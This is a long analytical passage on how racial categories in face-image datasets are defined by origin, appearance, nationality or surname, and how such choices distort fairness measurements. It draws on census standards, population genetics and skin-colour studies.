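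Geography doesn't explain why this group puts Nigerians, Indians and Bhutanese together. Lagos is about 8,000 kilometres from Delhi, and the Middle East lies between them. The group may have been based on skin colour, but many Bhutanese have Tibetan ancestry and look more like people in neighbouring parts of China than like Nigerians. Morales and colleagues describe the groups as "ethnic physical characteristics" but define each one by ancestral origin. They assigned people to the groups using software and a manual check of the faces.

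DiveFace's makers knew that three categories are too few for humanity, and mention that there are more than 5,000 ethnic groups. *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) explains that the aim was to make the categories as different from each other as possible, and that classifiers reach up to 98% accuracy on them. This accuracy shows that the labels follow a visible pattern, but not that Africans and Indians form a group, because a classifier could probably also learn a category that joined Swedes and Koreans if the labels were consistent. The choice of faces may also have raised the accuracy. DiveFace contains 24,000 of the 672,000 people in its source collection, so its makers could have filled it without using many doubtful cases.

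### An invented example

Suppose the maker of a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 faces wants to know how many of the people are South Asian. A rule based on origin counts 250 people, a rule based on appearance counts 220, and 190 people meet both.

| | South Asian by appearance | Not South Asian by appearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian by origin | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Not South Asian by origin | 30 | 720 | 750 |
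| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The 60 might include people from Nagaland, and the 30 might include some Ethiopians or Arabs whom annotators take for Indians. The label for these 90 people depends on which rule is used.

The two rules give the same answer for 910 faces out of 1,000, and kappa is 0.75, which many researchers would accept as good agreement. But 720 of those 910 faces are of people whom neither rule includes. Among the 280 people included by at least one rule, the two rules give different answers for 90, or almost a third. A maker who required both origin and looks would count 190 South Asians, while one who accepted either would count 280. Each count is correct under its own rule, but a later user can't tell from the label alone which rule was applied.

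### Indigenous Americans and multiracial people

The usual four groups don't include the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. An annotator who has to label a Quechua farmer from Peru must choose a group that doesn't fit, and different annotators may choose different ones. Khan and Fu cite research in which observers judged the race of Indigenous and Hispanic Americans less consistently than that of African and European Americans.

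DiveFace shows how a regional rule can go wrong. *SensitiveNets* defines one of its groups as people with origins in Europe, North America and Latin America, which, read literally, puts a Quechua farmer in the same group as Swedes. *Algorithmic Discrimination* limits the Latin Americans in that group to those "with European origin", which leaves the farmer without a group.

FairFace includes "Latino" as a category, but the category has no clear boundary because Latin Americans may have Indigenous, African, European or Asian ancestry, or several of these. In the 2020 US census, more than 23 million people, or 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. OMB (2024) saw this as a main sign that the federal categories no longer matched how people see themselves. A Maya woman from Guatemala fits two of OMB's current definitions,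 which list "Maya" as an example under American Indian and "Guatemalan" as an example under Hispanic or Latino.

A scheme that allows only one label per face can't fully describe multiracial people. Suppose a man has a Japanese mother and a Nigerian father. "East Asian" and "Black" both describe his ancestry, but each leaves out half of it. Choosing whether to label by origin or by looks would settle the Naga woman's label but not his, because his origin fits both categories.

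Having a separate category for every combination would soon become unmanageable, since four groups already produce 11 combinations of two or more. A single "mixed" category would keep the list short, but it would group this man with a woman of English and Indian descent, who may share neither his ancestry nor his looks. Members of the public raised the same objection when OMB asked for comments on its categories.

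Letting people choose several labels means they don't have to pick just one, but they may not use the option as expected. When officials added a note to a draft question saying that people could report more than one group, noticeably fewer people reported more than one. About half of the Afro-Latino Americans whom researchers interviewed chose only "Hispanic or Latino" on a combined question, although they had chosen both that and "Black" when they were recruited.

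### The Middle East and North Africa

The four-group scheme has no obvious place for the hundreds of millions of people who live in the Middle East and North Africa. Their region lies between Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and many of them resemble people from one or more of these. Morocco is only about 14 kilometres from Spain at the narrowest point, so defining "White" as "from Europe" would put people who look very similar in different categories.

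*Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) describes how the US government has substantially changed the way it measures race since the first census in 1790. Under the 1997 federal standard, people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa counted as White. In the latest change, in March 2024, OMB gave them their own category and limited "White" to people with origins in Europe. The new definitions applied at once to new federal forms, but agencies had five years to update existing ones. An Iranian American could therefore be White on an old form and Middle Eastern on a new one in the same week. This is less strange if the categories are, as OMB describes them, sociopolitical constructs rather than biological groups.

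Nearly all the public comments about the new category supported it. Many commenters wrote that counting people from the region as White did not reflect their lives, though a few replied that some people from the region do consider themselves White.

The new Middle Eastern or North African category also has unclear edges. In 1997 officials postponed it for further research because the public didn't agree on how to define it, for example by language or by geography. The 2024 definition covers anyone descended from the region's original peoples. It doesn't list the region's countries, but gives Lebanese, Iranian, Egyptian, Syrian, Iraqi and Israeli as examples. Some commenters wanted Armenian, Somali and Sudanese added as examples. OMB left them out because most people from these groups didn't choose the category when the Census Bureau offered it in a 2015 test that sampled 1.2 million homes.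 "Somali" is now an example under Black.

National borders cause problems here too. The standard lists "Iranian" under Middle Eastern or North African and "Pakistani" under Asian, so two Baloch cousins from opposite sides of the Iran–Pakistan border could belong to different categories.

Even the size of the group depends on the rule for deciding who belongs to it. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026) counted 3.1 million people in 2024 when they used only reported ancestry, and 5.2 million when they also used race, birthplace, language and family relationships.

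As of December 2026 the revised standard is still official, but its future is doubtful. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for compliance from March 2029 to September 2029. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans for adopting the standard, originally due in September 2025. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau has returned to the 1997 standard for its 2027 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey that experts see as a preview of the next census.

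The 2030 census may not ask about race. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed new limits on demographic questions and described race as an immaterial personal characteristic. According to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), the rule would bar questions about race and ethnicity, and most of the nearly 150,000 public comments opposed it. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) notes that the Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 2027 and the questions by April 2028.

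An image dataset that uses the label "White" therefore needs to state which year's standard the label follows. If one dataset takes its labels from forms that follow the 1997 standard and another from forms that follow the 2024 standard, a Lebanese American will be labeled White in the first but not in the second. This change in definition could partly explain a difference in error rates for White faces between the two datasets.

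### Objections

Racial categories can be useful for rough purposes even though their boundaries are vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet people use "bald" without difficulty. Similarly, if a collection of 10,000 faces contains only 20 that anyone would call Black, it has too few Black faces wherever the boundary is drawn.

But baldness depends only on the amount of hair, and the doubtful cases all lie near the cut-off. The Naga woman isn't near a cut-off, because she is clearly South Asian by origin and, to most observers, clearly East Asian by looks. Studying her face or her family tree more closely wouldn't settle the label. "South Asian" is ambiguous as well as vague, so anyone who needs more than a rough count has to choose first whether it means origin or looks.

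Another defence is that a category can have a prototype instead of a definition. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people judge many categories by resemblance to a typical member, so a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Annotators may well judge faces in a similar way, which would explain how they can label thousands of pictures without a written rule.

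Prototypes work less well as a replacement for the rule. Resemblance comes in degrees, so someone still has to decide how much is enough, and annotators from Delhi and Dallas may have different typical faces in mind. Biologists have grounds other than resemblance for counting penguins as birds, but a photograph gives an annotator no such grounds for counting the Naga woman as South Asian. She and everyone who looks like her will drop out of the category. Khan and Fu's experiments suggest that this happens to some ethnic groups. Khan said in Northeastern University's *Taking Stereotypes out of Facial Recognition Software*, "Most people aren't stereotypes." A dataset maker who relies on prototypes could at least state that "South Asian" means "looks typically South Asian to our annotators", so that users know not to apply the results to South Asians in general.

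Labelling errors can distort comparisons between groups, even when the errors are random and the groups are large. They cancel out in a simple count only if equally many people are wrongly included and wrongly left out. Suppose a system fails on 10% of one group and 2% of another group of the same size, and annotators mislabel a random tenth of each group as the other. The measured rates will be about 9.2% and 2.8%, so the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.4.

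Errors do more damage when they fall on particular kinds of people. In the invented dataset, suppose the system fails on 30% of the 60 people who are South Asian only by origin, and on 10% of everyone else who is South Asian under either rule. The failure rate for South Asians is then 14.8% under the origin rule and 10% under the appearance rule. A million faces with the same mix would give the same two rates. Khan and Fu found that their classifiers disagreed in this systematic way, with some people receiving conflicting labels on many of their photographs and others on hardly any. The objection therefore fails for most fairness tests.

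The most practical proposal is to use finer categories, which prevent some strange groupings, as the new Middle Eastern or North African category shows. But a longer list has more boundaries, and the groups on either side become harder to tell apart by eye. In Katti and Arun's study, 129 people sorted faces into North and South Indian and were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the researchers had left ambiguous states out of both regions. The participants also tended to agree with one another, sometimes on the wrong answer, so they seem to have shared an idea of a northern face that some northerners don't match.

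In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with larger groups. Their 19 raters correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The researchers merged those three groups into "Others" for their study of AI-generated faces. An Indian face therefore shares a category with Nigerian faces in DiveFace and with Mexican and Lebanese faces in this study. Nineteen raters is a small sample, but a face-analysis network also separated the three groups less clearly than the others, so the confusion probably isn't specific to these raters.

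Finer categories work better when people report their own group. The Naga woman can write "Naga" on a form, and nobody has to decide whether she looks South Asian. But finer categories have fewer people in each, and OMB warns that smaller samples make differences harder to detect and people easier to identify. If a dataset has 5,000 South Asians and 12 of them are Naga, 12 is too few to show whether a system works as well for Naga people as for others.

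## How the categories follow geographic origin

Category names such as "South Asian" refer loosely to places, but few image datasets record where anyone's ancestors lived. Dataset makers have mostly used facts that are easier to find, such as a celebrity's nationality, a country named in a caption, or a surname. Each of these is a clue to ancestry but is misleading for some people.

### Nationality in Racial Faces in the Wild and BUPT

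According to Yucer and colleagues, RFW is the test set that face recognition researchers use most. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) describe building it from Microsoft's celebrity dataset MS-Celeb-1M. They chose Asians and Indians by the "Nationality" entry in Freebase, a database of facts that Google ran until 2016. For Caucasians and Africans, they used Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, to estimate race from the pictures. They kept a person only if Face++ assigned the same race to most of that person's images, and they checked some of its low-confidence results.

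| RFW group | Basis of selection | People | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Nationality in Freebase | 2,492 | 9,688 |
| Indian | Nationality in Freebase | 2,984 | 10,308 |
| Caucasian | Race estimated by Face++ | 2,959 | 10,196 |
| African | Race estimated by Face++ | 2,995 | 10,415 |

The labels therefore have two meanings within one dataset. "Indian" starts from nationality, while "African" is a judgement about looks. A Black American singer can be in the African group, and a Naga actress with Indian nationality can be in the Indian group even if most annotators would call her East Asian. A British comedian whose parents came from Delhi doesn't qualify as Indian by nationality, and he could be in the Caucasian group if Face++ classified him as Caucasian in most of his pictures. Wang and colleagues cleaned all the images by hand, which may have removed some such people, but they don't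 say what rule they followed. Their description of the method also doesn't list the nationalities that count as Asian, so a user can't tell whether Filipinos, Kazakhs or Iranians qualified.

People entered the Caucasian or African group only if Face++ classified them consistently, which removed many people of ambiguous appearance. The nationality rule had no such filter. This could affect comparisons such as the one between Caucasians and Indians. On RFW's difficult pairs, four commercial systems averaged 90.3% accuracy for Caucasians and 86.3% for Indians. The difference in filtering can't easily explain the larger gap between Caucasians and Africans (81.9%), since Face++ selected both groups. Face++ was also one of the four systems, and *UFPR-PEs* lists RFW among the benchmarks whose construction partly overlaps with the models later tested on them.

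Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar method to build two training sets named BUPT, after their university in Beijing. They found only about 2,000 Indians and 5,000 Asians in MS-Celeb-1M, so they searched Google for more people with suitable nationalities in Freebase, then cleaned the results with software and by hand. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, about 7,000 for each race, so most of its Indians must have come from the extra search.

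The other set, BUPT-Globalface, has 2 million images of 38,000 people, in proportions meant to match the world's racial make-up. But no world census counts people as Caucasian, Indian, Asian or African. Population figures come by country, so matching them requires a rule that assigns Brazilians, Iranians and Indonesians each to one of the four races, and Wang and Deng don't state one.

Later users would struggle to repeat the selection because Freebase has closed and MS-Celeb-1M is no longer officially available. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that people still search for and use MS-Celeb-1M.

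### From a country to a race

McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) inferred race from country more carefully in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*. They wanted to train a model to generate faces of four racial groups for testing commercial face-analysis systems. Software extracted the nationalities of people in MS-Celeb-1M from online biographies. Because many countries have mixed populations, the researchers used United Nations figures to pick countries with more uniform populations.

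The countries were still odd choices. The White faces all came from Australia, which has Aboriginal people and large communities of Chinese and Indian descent. The Black faces came from 363 people in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, 238 of them South African. About 9% of South Africans were white in the 2011 census, and the share may be higher among internationally known celebrities. The paper describes no check on the race of individual faces. Five online workers judged the gender and quality of the synthetic images, but not their race.

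If white South Africans were among the "Black" training faces, some of the synthetic Black faces would be too light-skinned, and the test would probably understate the errors on Black people. IBM's face detector still missed 16.9% of the synthetic Black faces, compared with about 4% of the Northeast Asian ones.

Captions are weaker evidence than biographies, because a caption that mentions Kenya may describe a photo of a Danish tourist. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used captions only to find candidates, which three models then had to confirm. The researchers linked each world region on the United Nations list to a racial category. They then moved Iran from South Asian to Middle Eastern, dropped Afghanistan, and added the United States to the Black list as well as the White one. They call these choices subjective.

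The regional list put the Caribbean under Latino, so "Jamaica" and "Haiti" were search words for Latino faces, although most people in both countries have African ancestry. Of a million candidates for each category, all three models confirmed 33.5% of the Black ones but 2.7% of the Latino ones. A likely reason for this difference is that Latin Americans vary so much in appearance that a country name is a poor predictor of what someone looks like. Tourists and vague captions can't explain much of it, since they affect African countries too. A race classifier was then trained on the confirmed images, so it learned from people whose appearance the models associated with their supposed origin.

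Models that learn from captioned images can also make the reverse inference, from a face to a country. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested which countries models matched with faces from FairFace. One model, BLIP-2, matched 80% of the Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo and 67% of the White faces with the United States. Another, OpenCLIP, favoured Ethiopia and Brazil for Black faces. The disagreement suggests that these answers depend more on each model's training than on anything visible in the face.

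### One family and four kinds of origin

Country of residence, nationality, birthplace and ancestry often coincide, but migration can make them differ. Suppose a woman from Gujarat, in western India, moves to Uganda when she marries. Her son is born in Kampala. In 1972 Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, expels the country's Asians, and the family settles in Leicester and takes British nationality. Her granddaughter, whose parents are both Gujarati, is born in Leicester and now works in Dubai. The table shows the result of applying the LAION country list to each fact.

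| | Residence | Nationality | Birthplace | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | UK: White | British: White | India: South Asian | South Asian |
| Son | UK: White | British: White | Uganda: Black | South Asian |
| Granddaughter | UAE: Middle Eastern | British: White | UK: White | South Asian |

Only ancestry gives all three family members the label that most people would expect. The LAION researchers' confirmation step would probably have removed the worst mistakes, but only by dropping the family from the dataset. RFW's nationality rule would not count any of them as Indian either.

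In countries with little immigration, the four facts usually match. Nationality is a fairly good guide to ancestry for Japanese celebrities, but a poor one for British, Brazilian or South African celebrities. A dataset maker can't correct for this with a better list of countries, because people within one country have different ancestries.

Place data can still be useful if the label states exactly what it records. The US standards agency NIST has measured face recognition errors by country of birth without turning the countries into races. Sony's image dataset FHIBE asks people to report their ancestry. *Deep Architectures for Face Attributes* (2016) used EthniCelebs, a website that lists the family origins of more than 15,000 celebrities in terms as specific as "Austro-Hungarian Jewish". Its classifier used only nine ethnic groups, which discarded most of that detail.

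### Surnames

The name Patel suggests Gujarati ancestry whether the family lives in Kampala, Leicester or Dubai. Researchers who study American voters often estimate race from surnames, using census data on how people with each name identify. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested such tools on North Carolina voters who had reported being White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Tools that used only surnames labeled 63.5% of them correctly, while giving everyone the same label would have been right for about 28%. Surnames are therefore informative, but a poor way to label one person. Many Black and White Americans have the same surnames, partly because of slavery.

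The census file also omits names that occur fewer than 100 times. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that this cut-off mostly affects names common in immigrant communities. For Asian and Hispanic voters whose names are missing, the standard method of combining surname and address does barely better than a baseline.

Marriage causes another kind of error. If the Patel granddaughter married a man named Murphy and took his name, a surname tool would probably class her as White. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) examines North Carolina voter records for women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. Using their current surname, first name and address, the method classified only 13.5% of the Asian women and 10.9% of the Hispanic women correctly. With their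 earlier surname, those figures rose to 40.1% and 50.6%. An image dataset that took race from the surnames of the people shown would have the same problem.

*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) assigned an ethnicity to drivers on an online platform by name, then used facial recognition to correct it. The software moved 2.5% of drivers with French names and 5% of those with Arabic names into a sub-Saharan African category. This probably identified some people whose names didn't indicate their African ancestry. But because the software could change a name-based label based on a driver's face, the final label mixed origin and looks, as in RFW.

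### How much human variation lies between groups

Better records would fix many of these mistakes, but they would not help if ancestry does not divide naturally into a few races. Geneticists have argued for half a century about whether it does.

In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972), Richard Lewontin measured how much of human genetic variation lies between races. He used 17 genes for blood groups and proteins, and sorted populations into seven races. He found that 85.4% of the variation was within populations, such as Italians or Zulus, 8.3% was between populations of the same race, and only 6.3% was between races. On average, then, two people from the same population differ at these genes nearly as much as two people from different continents. Lewontin concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic significance.

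The statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards accepted Lewontin's figures but rejected his conclusion in *Human Genetic Diversity: Lewontin's Fallacy* (2003). Lewontin had examined each gene separately and averaged the results. Edwards pointed out that this ignores the information in how genes vary together. Many genes considered together can identify a person's population even if each one alone is nearly useless for doing so.

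A simplified example shows why. Suppose a genetic marker, a place in the DNA where people differ, has two variants, and the first occurs in 70% of people in population A and 30% of people in population B. About 84% of the variation at this marker is within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure. Someone who guesses a person's population from this marker alone will be wrong 30% of the time. With more independent markers like it, the guesser can choose the population that most of them favour, and errors soon become rare.

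| Number of markers | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 21 | 3% |
| 51 | 0.1% |

Most real markers differ less between populations than this, so researchers need more of them, but modern tests read hundreds of thousands.

Lewontin was right that most genetic variation is within populations, and Edwards was right that DNA can nevertheless show which population a person comes from. The dispute is about what makes a classification significant. Lewontin's figures are evidence against racial classification if races must differ greatly from one another across the genome, but not if it is enough that people can be sorted correctly.

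But DNA can also be used to sort people correctly into many groups that nobody calls races. John Novembre and colleagues (2008) used DNA to estimate where in Europe people's families came from. They placed half of the people within 310 kilometres of their reported origin and 90% within 700 kilometres. If a group were a race whenever its members could be identified from DNA, Portuguese and Poles would probably be different races. Edwards's arithmetic also starts with two populations chosen in advance, so it can't show where the boundaries between populations should be.

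### How a clustering program finds groups

A clustering program appears to avoid this problem, because nobody tells it which population anyone belongs to. The best-known program, *structure*, works roughly like this:

1. The researcher supplies the DNA data and chooses the number of clusters, called K.
2. The program makes a random guess about how much of each person's DNA comes from each of the K clusters.
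3. From these guesses, it estimates how common each genetic variant is in each cluster.
4. It revises each person's shares to fit those estimates.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 thousands of times, until the results settle.
6. It reports K shares for each person, which add up to 100%.

If a researcher sets K, the number of clusters, to 3, the program might assign 90% of a person's DNA to cluster 1, 8% to cluster 2 and 2% to cluster 3. If the researcher changes K to 5, the program divides the same person's DNA among five clusters. Researchers can compare how well different values of K fit the data, but often several values are useful and none is clearly correct.

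Noah Rosenberg and colleagues (2002) ran this program on 377 markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations. With K set to 5, the clusters largely matched five regions: Africa; Europe, the Middle East and Central and South Asia together; East Asia; Oceania; and the Americas. The program found these clusters without any information about geography. But differences between regions accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation. With K set to 6, the extra cluster was mostly the Kalash, a people of a few thousand in the mountains of northern Pakistan.

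None of these results match the four groups common in computer vision. The five-cluster result puts Pakistanis with Europeans, whereas RFW separates Indians from Caucasians, and it has clusters for the Americas and Oceania, which RFW leaves out.

The result also depended on which populations the researchers sampled. The 52 populations included several from Pakistan but none from India. When Rosenberg and colleagues studied 432 people from 15 Indian groups in 2006, they found that South Asians formed a major genetic group of their own. This is closer to RFW's scheme, but it came from adding Indians to the sample, and adding people from other poorly sampled regions could produce more groups.

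### Gaps in the sample and gradual change

David Serre and Svante Pääbo (2004) objected more generally to how researchers sampled people. Researchers who collect DNA only in Lisbon and Beijing will find two distinct groups, but if they also sample towns along the route, they may find gradual change with no obvious place to draw a line. Serre and Pääbo reanalysed the worldwide data with people chosen more evenly across the globe. They found that genetic variants became more or less common gradually, and concluded that there was no reason to assume major genetic breaks between continents.

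Rosenberg and colleagues replied in 2005 with an analysis of 993 genetic markers. They found that the clusters appeared reliably if there were enough data, and that spreading the sample more evenly made little difference. Genetic difference increased gradually with geographic distance, as Serre and Pääbo had found, but two populations on opposite sides of a barrier such as an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara differed slightly more than two equally distant populations on the same side. The researchers added that their clusters were not evidence for any particular concept of biological race.

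The larger study is good evidence that the clusters are more than an accident of sampling. It also confirms that most of the change is gradual, so Serre and Pääbo's main point about boundaries still holds. The small jumps help explain why a program set to find five clusters finds those five. People on either side of the Sahara or the Himalayas are still not separate types, and many who live near the barriers have ancestors from both sides.

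### Ancient DNA and mixture

DNA from ancient skeletons has shown that today's populations are mixtures. Khan and Fu cite this research as a reason not to treat races as separate groups, because most present-day populations formed fairly recently from older ones that don't fit modern categories.

Europeans are the best-studied case of mixed ancestry. Most descend from at least three populations: hunter-gatherers already in Europe, farmers who began arriving from Anatolia over 8,000 years ago, and herders who came from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas about 5,000 years ago. Many South Asians also have ancestors from the steppe, as well as ancestors related to ancient Iranians and to South Asia's earlier hunter-gatherers. In India, major groups mixed widely between about 4,200 and 1,900 years ago.

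"White" and "South Asian" name groups that share some ancestors and took roughly their present form within the last few thousand years. The geneticist David Reich has written that around 10,000 years ago western Eurasia had at least four populations that differed from one another about as much as Europeans and East Asians do today. A clustering program run on those people's DNA could have found groups that no longer exist.

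Recent ancestry is still real. A person can have mostly Gujarati ancestors over the last 500 years even though Gujaratis are an old mixture. But the groups that correctly describe ancestry at one date may be wrong for another.

### What DNA can and cannot settle about race labels

Spencer identifies the OMB's five races with five genetic populations. He can accept nearly all of these findings, because the theory doesn't require five to be the only correct number of clusters and allows people to belong partly to several races.

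Spencer's defenders can also point to a study by Hua Tang and colleagues (2005), which compared genetic clusters with self-identified race for 3,636 people in the United States and Taiwan. The participants described themselves as White, African American, East Asian or Hispanic. For these groups, at least, ancestry and self-identified race agreed closely, and only five people fell into a cluster that didn't match the group they had named.

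That is a reasonable defence of a limited claim. But Tang and colleagues' sample had no South Asian group, and the five clusters don't match the official races perfectly. Pakistanis, for example, are officially Asian but fell into the same cluster as Europeans. A defender could answer that the OMB misclassifies some people. That would keep the theory consistent with the clusters, but it would make the official label a poor guide to a person's race under the theory.

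How many races to put on a list is still a choice. Predicting which genetic variants a patient carries may require dozens of populations, while tracing the first human migrations may require three. DNA can show that a proposed division follows real differences, but many divisions do, so genetic data can't determine which one to use for labelling photographs.

The fact that DNA can identify ancestry does not show that ancestry is visible in a face. Edwards's argument depends on having many independent clues, and most of the markers geneticists use have no effect on appearance. A photograph shows far fewer traits, and some of these, such as the dark skin of West Africans and Melanesians, are shared by people who are not closely related. Hair and skin also change with styling and sun, while DNA markers stay the same.

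Some classifiers seem to detect quite specific origins. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Do They All Look the Same?*, trained a network to sort faces into Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and it was right 75% of the time, against 33% for guessing. They reported human accuracy of 39%, but that figure came from a website rather than a test on the same pictures. The faces came from the Twitter profiles of people who followed a Chinese, Japanese or Korean public figure and used the matching language. The researchers found that the groups differed in fringes and smiling as well as eyebrows, so the network may have learned hairstyles and habits of posing for profile pictures. Its labels recorded language, so a woman of Korean descent whose family had lived in Osaka for three generations would have counted as Japanese if she wrote in Japanese.

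## How the categories follow physical appearance

A race label might describe how people look even if it is a poor record of where their ancestors lived. How well it describes appearance depends on how alike people with the same label look and how much they differ from people with other labels. Researchers have measured this best for skin colour.

### Skin colour within Africa and South Asia

To measure skin colour, researchers hold a small device against the skin, shine light on it and record how much the skin reflects. Many studies convert the result into a melanin index, which is higher for darker skin.

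The label "African" covers people with very different skin colors. Crawford and colleagues (2017, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Out of Africa*) measured the melanin index of the inner arm in 2,092 people in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Botswana. Values ranged from about 50 to more than 125. Nilo-Saharan-speaking herders in East Africa had the darkest skin, and San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa had the lightest. *Focus on African diversity confirms complexity of skin pigmentation genetics* (Lasisi and Shriver, 2018) reports that the KhoeSan, the wider group that includes the San, separated from other populations about 100,000 years ago.

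A single small country can contain much of this variation. *The Admixture Structure and Genetic Variation of the Archipelago of Cape Verde* reports individual values from 29.6 to 97.9. The average was 63 on the island of Santiago and 50 on neighbouring Fogo.

South Asians also vary widely. *The Light Skin Allele of SLC24A5 in South Asians and Europeans* (Basu Mallick, Iliescu and colleagues, 2013) reports values from 28 to 79 among 1,674 people in India. It compares these with published ranges of 20 to 39 for Europeans and 32 to 80 for African Americans. The Indian range covers nearly all of the African American range and about half of the European range.

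Ranges depend on a few extreme people, but averages within India also differ greatly. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, 30 members of the Yadava caste averaged 57.9, almost the same as the average for 173 African Caribbean people in Britain (57.8). Twenty-two Brahmins from the same state averaged 41.4. Both caste samples are small, but the gap between their averages is larger than the gap between the average African American and the average person in either of the study's two Indian samples.

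People can also have similar skin colour for different genetic reasons. Basu Mallick and colleagues found that one variant of a gene called SLC24A5 explained about 27% of the variation in skin colour among three farming castes. South Asians and Europeans inherited this variant from a common source, but it is almost absent in East Asia and very rare in Northeast India. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018), Europeans and East Asians evolved light skin at least partly independently. A light-skinned Punjabi woman may therefore owe her colour to the same variant as a Swede, while an equally light-skinned Japanese woman owes hers to other variants.

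The same gene helps explain how a brother and sister with the same ancestors can look different. *Genomic Ancestry, Self-Reported "Color" and Quantitative Measures of Skin Pigmentation*, a study of Brazilian siblings, found that people with two copies of the darker variant had a melanin index about 5 points higher than people with none, after allowing for ancestry.

### How far skin colour separates the groups

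*Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the skin colour of eight self-identified ethnic groups using 14,532 measurements from a public archive. The measurements use CIELAB, a colour system designed to match human vision, which describes each colour by its lightness (L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white), redness (a*) and yellowness (b*). Average lightness ranged from 39.6 for Africans to 63.5 for Japanese people, who were slightly lighter than Caucasians (61.2).

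For each skin colour measurement in one group, Lu and colleagues looked for the closest colour in another group. In the median comparison, 89.4% of measurements had a match so close that most people would not see a difference. This test is lenient because one match is enough, even if that colour is rare in the other group. The data also combine ten body parts, including the palm, which is light even in people with dark skin, so a dark-skinned man's palm could match a light-skinned man's forehead.

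The second method divided the possible colours into small cubes and counted how many cubes two groups shared. The median overlap was 60.5%. This method also gives rare colours as much weight as common ones, and a group with few measurements will probably fill fewer cubes. The African group had the fewest measurements and filled the fewest cubes, even though its lightness varied more than any other group's.

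Lu and colleagues report averages and spreads that allow a rough estimate of how often someone would be wrong if they used lightness alone to decide which of two groups a measurement came from. The estimate assumes that lightness in each group follows a bell curve.

| Groups compared | Wrong guesses from lightness alone |
|---|---|
| Caucasian and Japanese | 41% |
| Caucasian and Pakistani | 24% |
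| Pakistani and African | 16% |
| Caucasian and African | 4% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that skin colour is a poor indicator of ethnicity. That is true of most of their groups, but lightness separates Africans from Caucasians well. Leaving out palms would probably improve the separation. However, all the archive's South Asians are Pakistani, and adding darker-skinned groups from southern India would increase the overlap with Africans.

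The label that a skin colour suggests also depends on the proportion of each group in the dataset. Under the same assumption, a lightness of 46 is about equally common among the Pakistanis and the Africans. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, a person with that skin colour is about equally likely to belong to either group. If the dataset has ten Pakistanis for every African, about nine in ten people with that skin colour will be Pakistani.

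### Face shape and hair

Annotators also look at the shape of the face. According to *Race and global patterns of phenotypic variation* (2009), researchers can measure a skull and identify with high accuracy which part of the world it comes from, even though skulls vary a great deal within each population. As with DNA, many weak clues together can identify a group. *Multivariate apportionment of global human craniometric diversity* found that some aspects of skull shape differ between regions more than most genes do.

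This is the best evidence that racial categories follow something visible besides colour. But *Race and global patterns of phenotypic variation* also reports that skull shape has no abrupt boundaries between regions and that skin colour changes gradually from place to place. It concludes that the number of races and the cut-offs between them are arbitrary, and that race is at best a crude first approximation of how human appearance varies. Skulls lack the eyelids, lips and hair that annotators see, so accuracy on skulls may not carry over to photographs.

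Hair can vary as much as skin within one small region. *Skin Color Variation in Orang Asli Tribes of Peninsular Malaysia* describes three indigenous groups that together make up 0.5% of Malaysia's population. The Negrito have dark skin and curly hair, the Proto-Malay have lighter skin and straight hair, and the Senoi have wavy hair and a wide range of skin colour. FairFace's label "Southeast Asian", taken literally, would cover all three.

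Populations that live far apart can also have similar skin and hair. *Adaptation of human skin color in various populations* describes hunter-gatherers with dark skin, curly hair and short stature in Central Africa, the Andaman Islands, Southeast Asia and Oceania. Researchers still disagree about whether these groups inherited the traits from common ancestors or evolved them separately. The Andaman Islands belong to India, so an Andamanese man is "Indian" by nationality, but many annotators would probably label his photograph "Black".

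### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Most image datasets with skin-tone labels use a scale with a few steps. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created the best-known one in 1975 to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, which helps doctors choose a dose for ultraviolet treatment. Del Bino and colleagues explain that it began as a questionnaire for white people, who reported how red their skin was a day after their first unprotected sun exposure in early summer and how tanned it was after a week. Their answers placed them in one of four types, from skin that always burns to skin that tans easily.

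Doctors later added type V for brown skin and type VI for dark skin, defining them by colour or ethnic origin instead of by burning and tanning. This makes the scale an awkward replacement for race, since its two darkest types were partly racial categories to begin with. People's answers also vary over time, with only two in three placing themselves in the same type when researchers repeated the questions a few months later.

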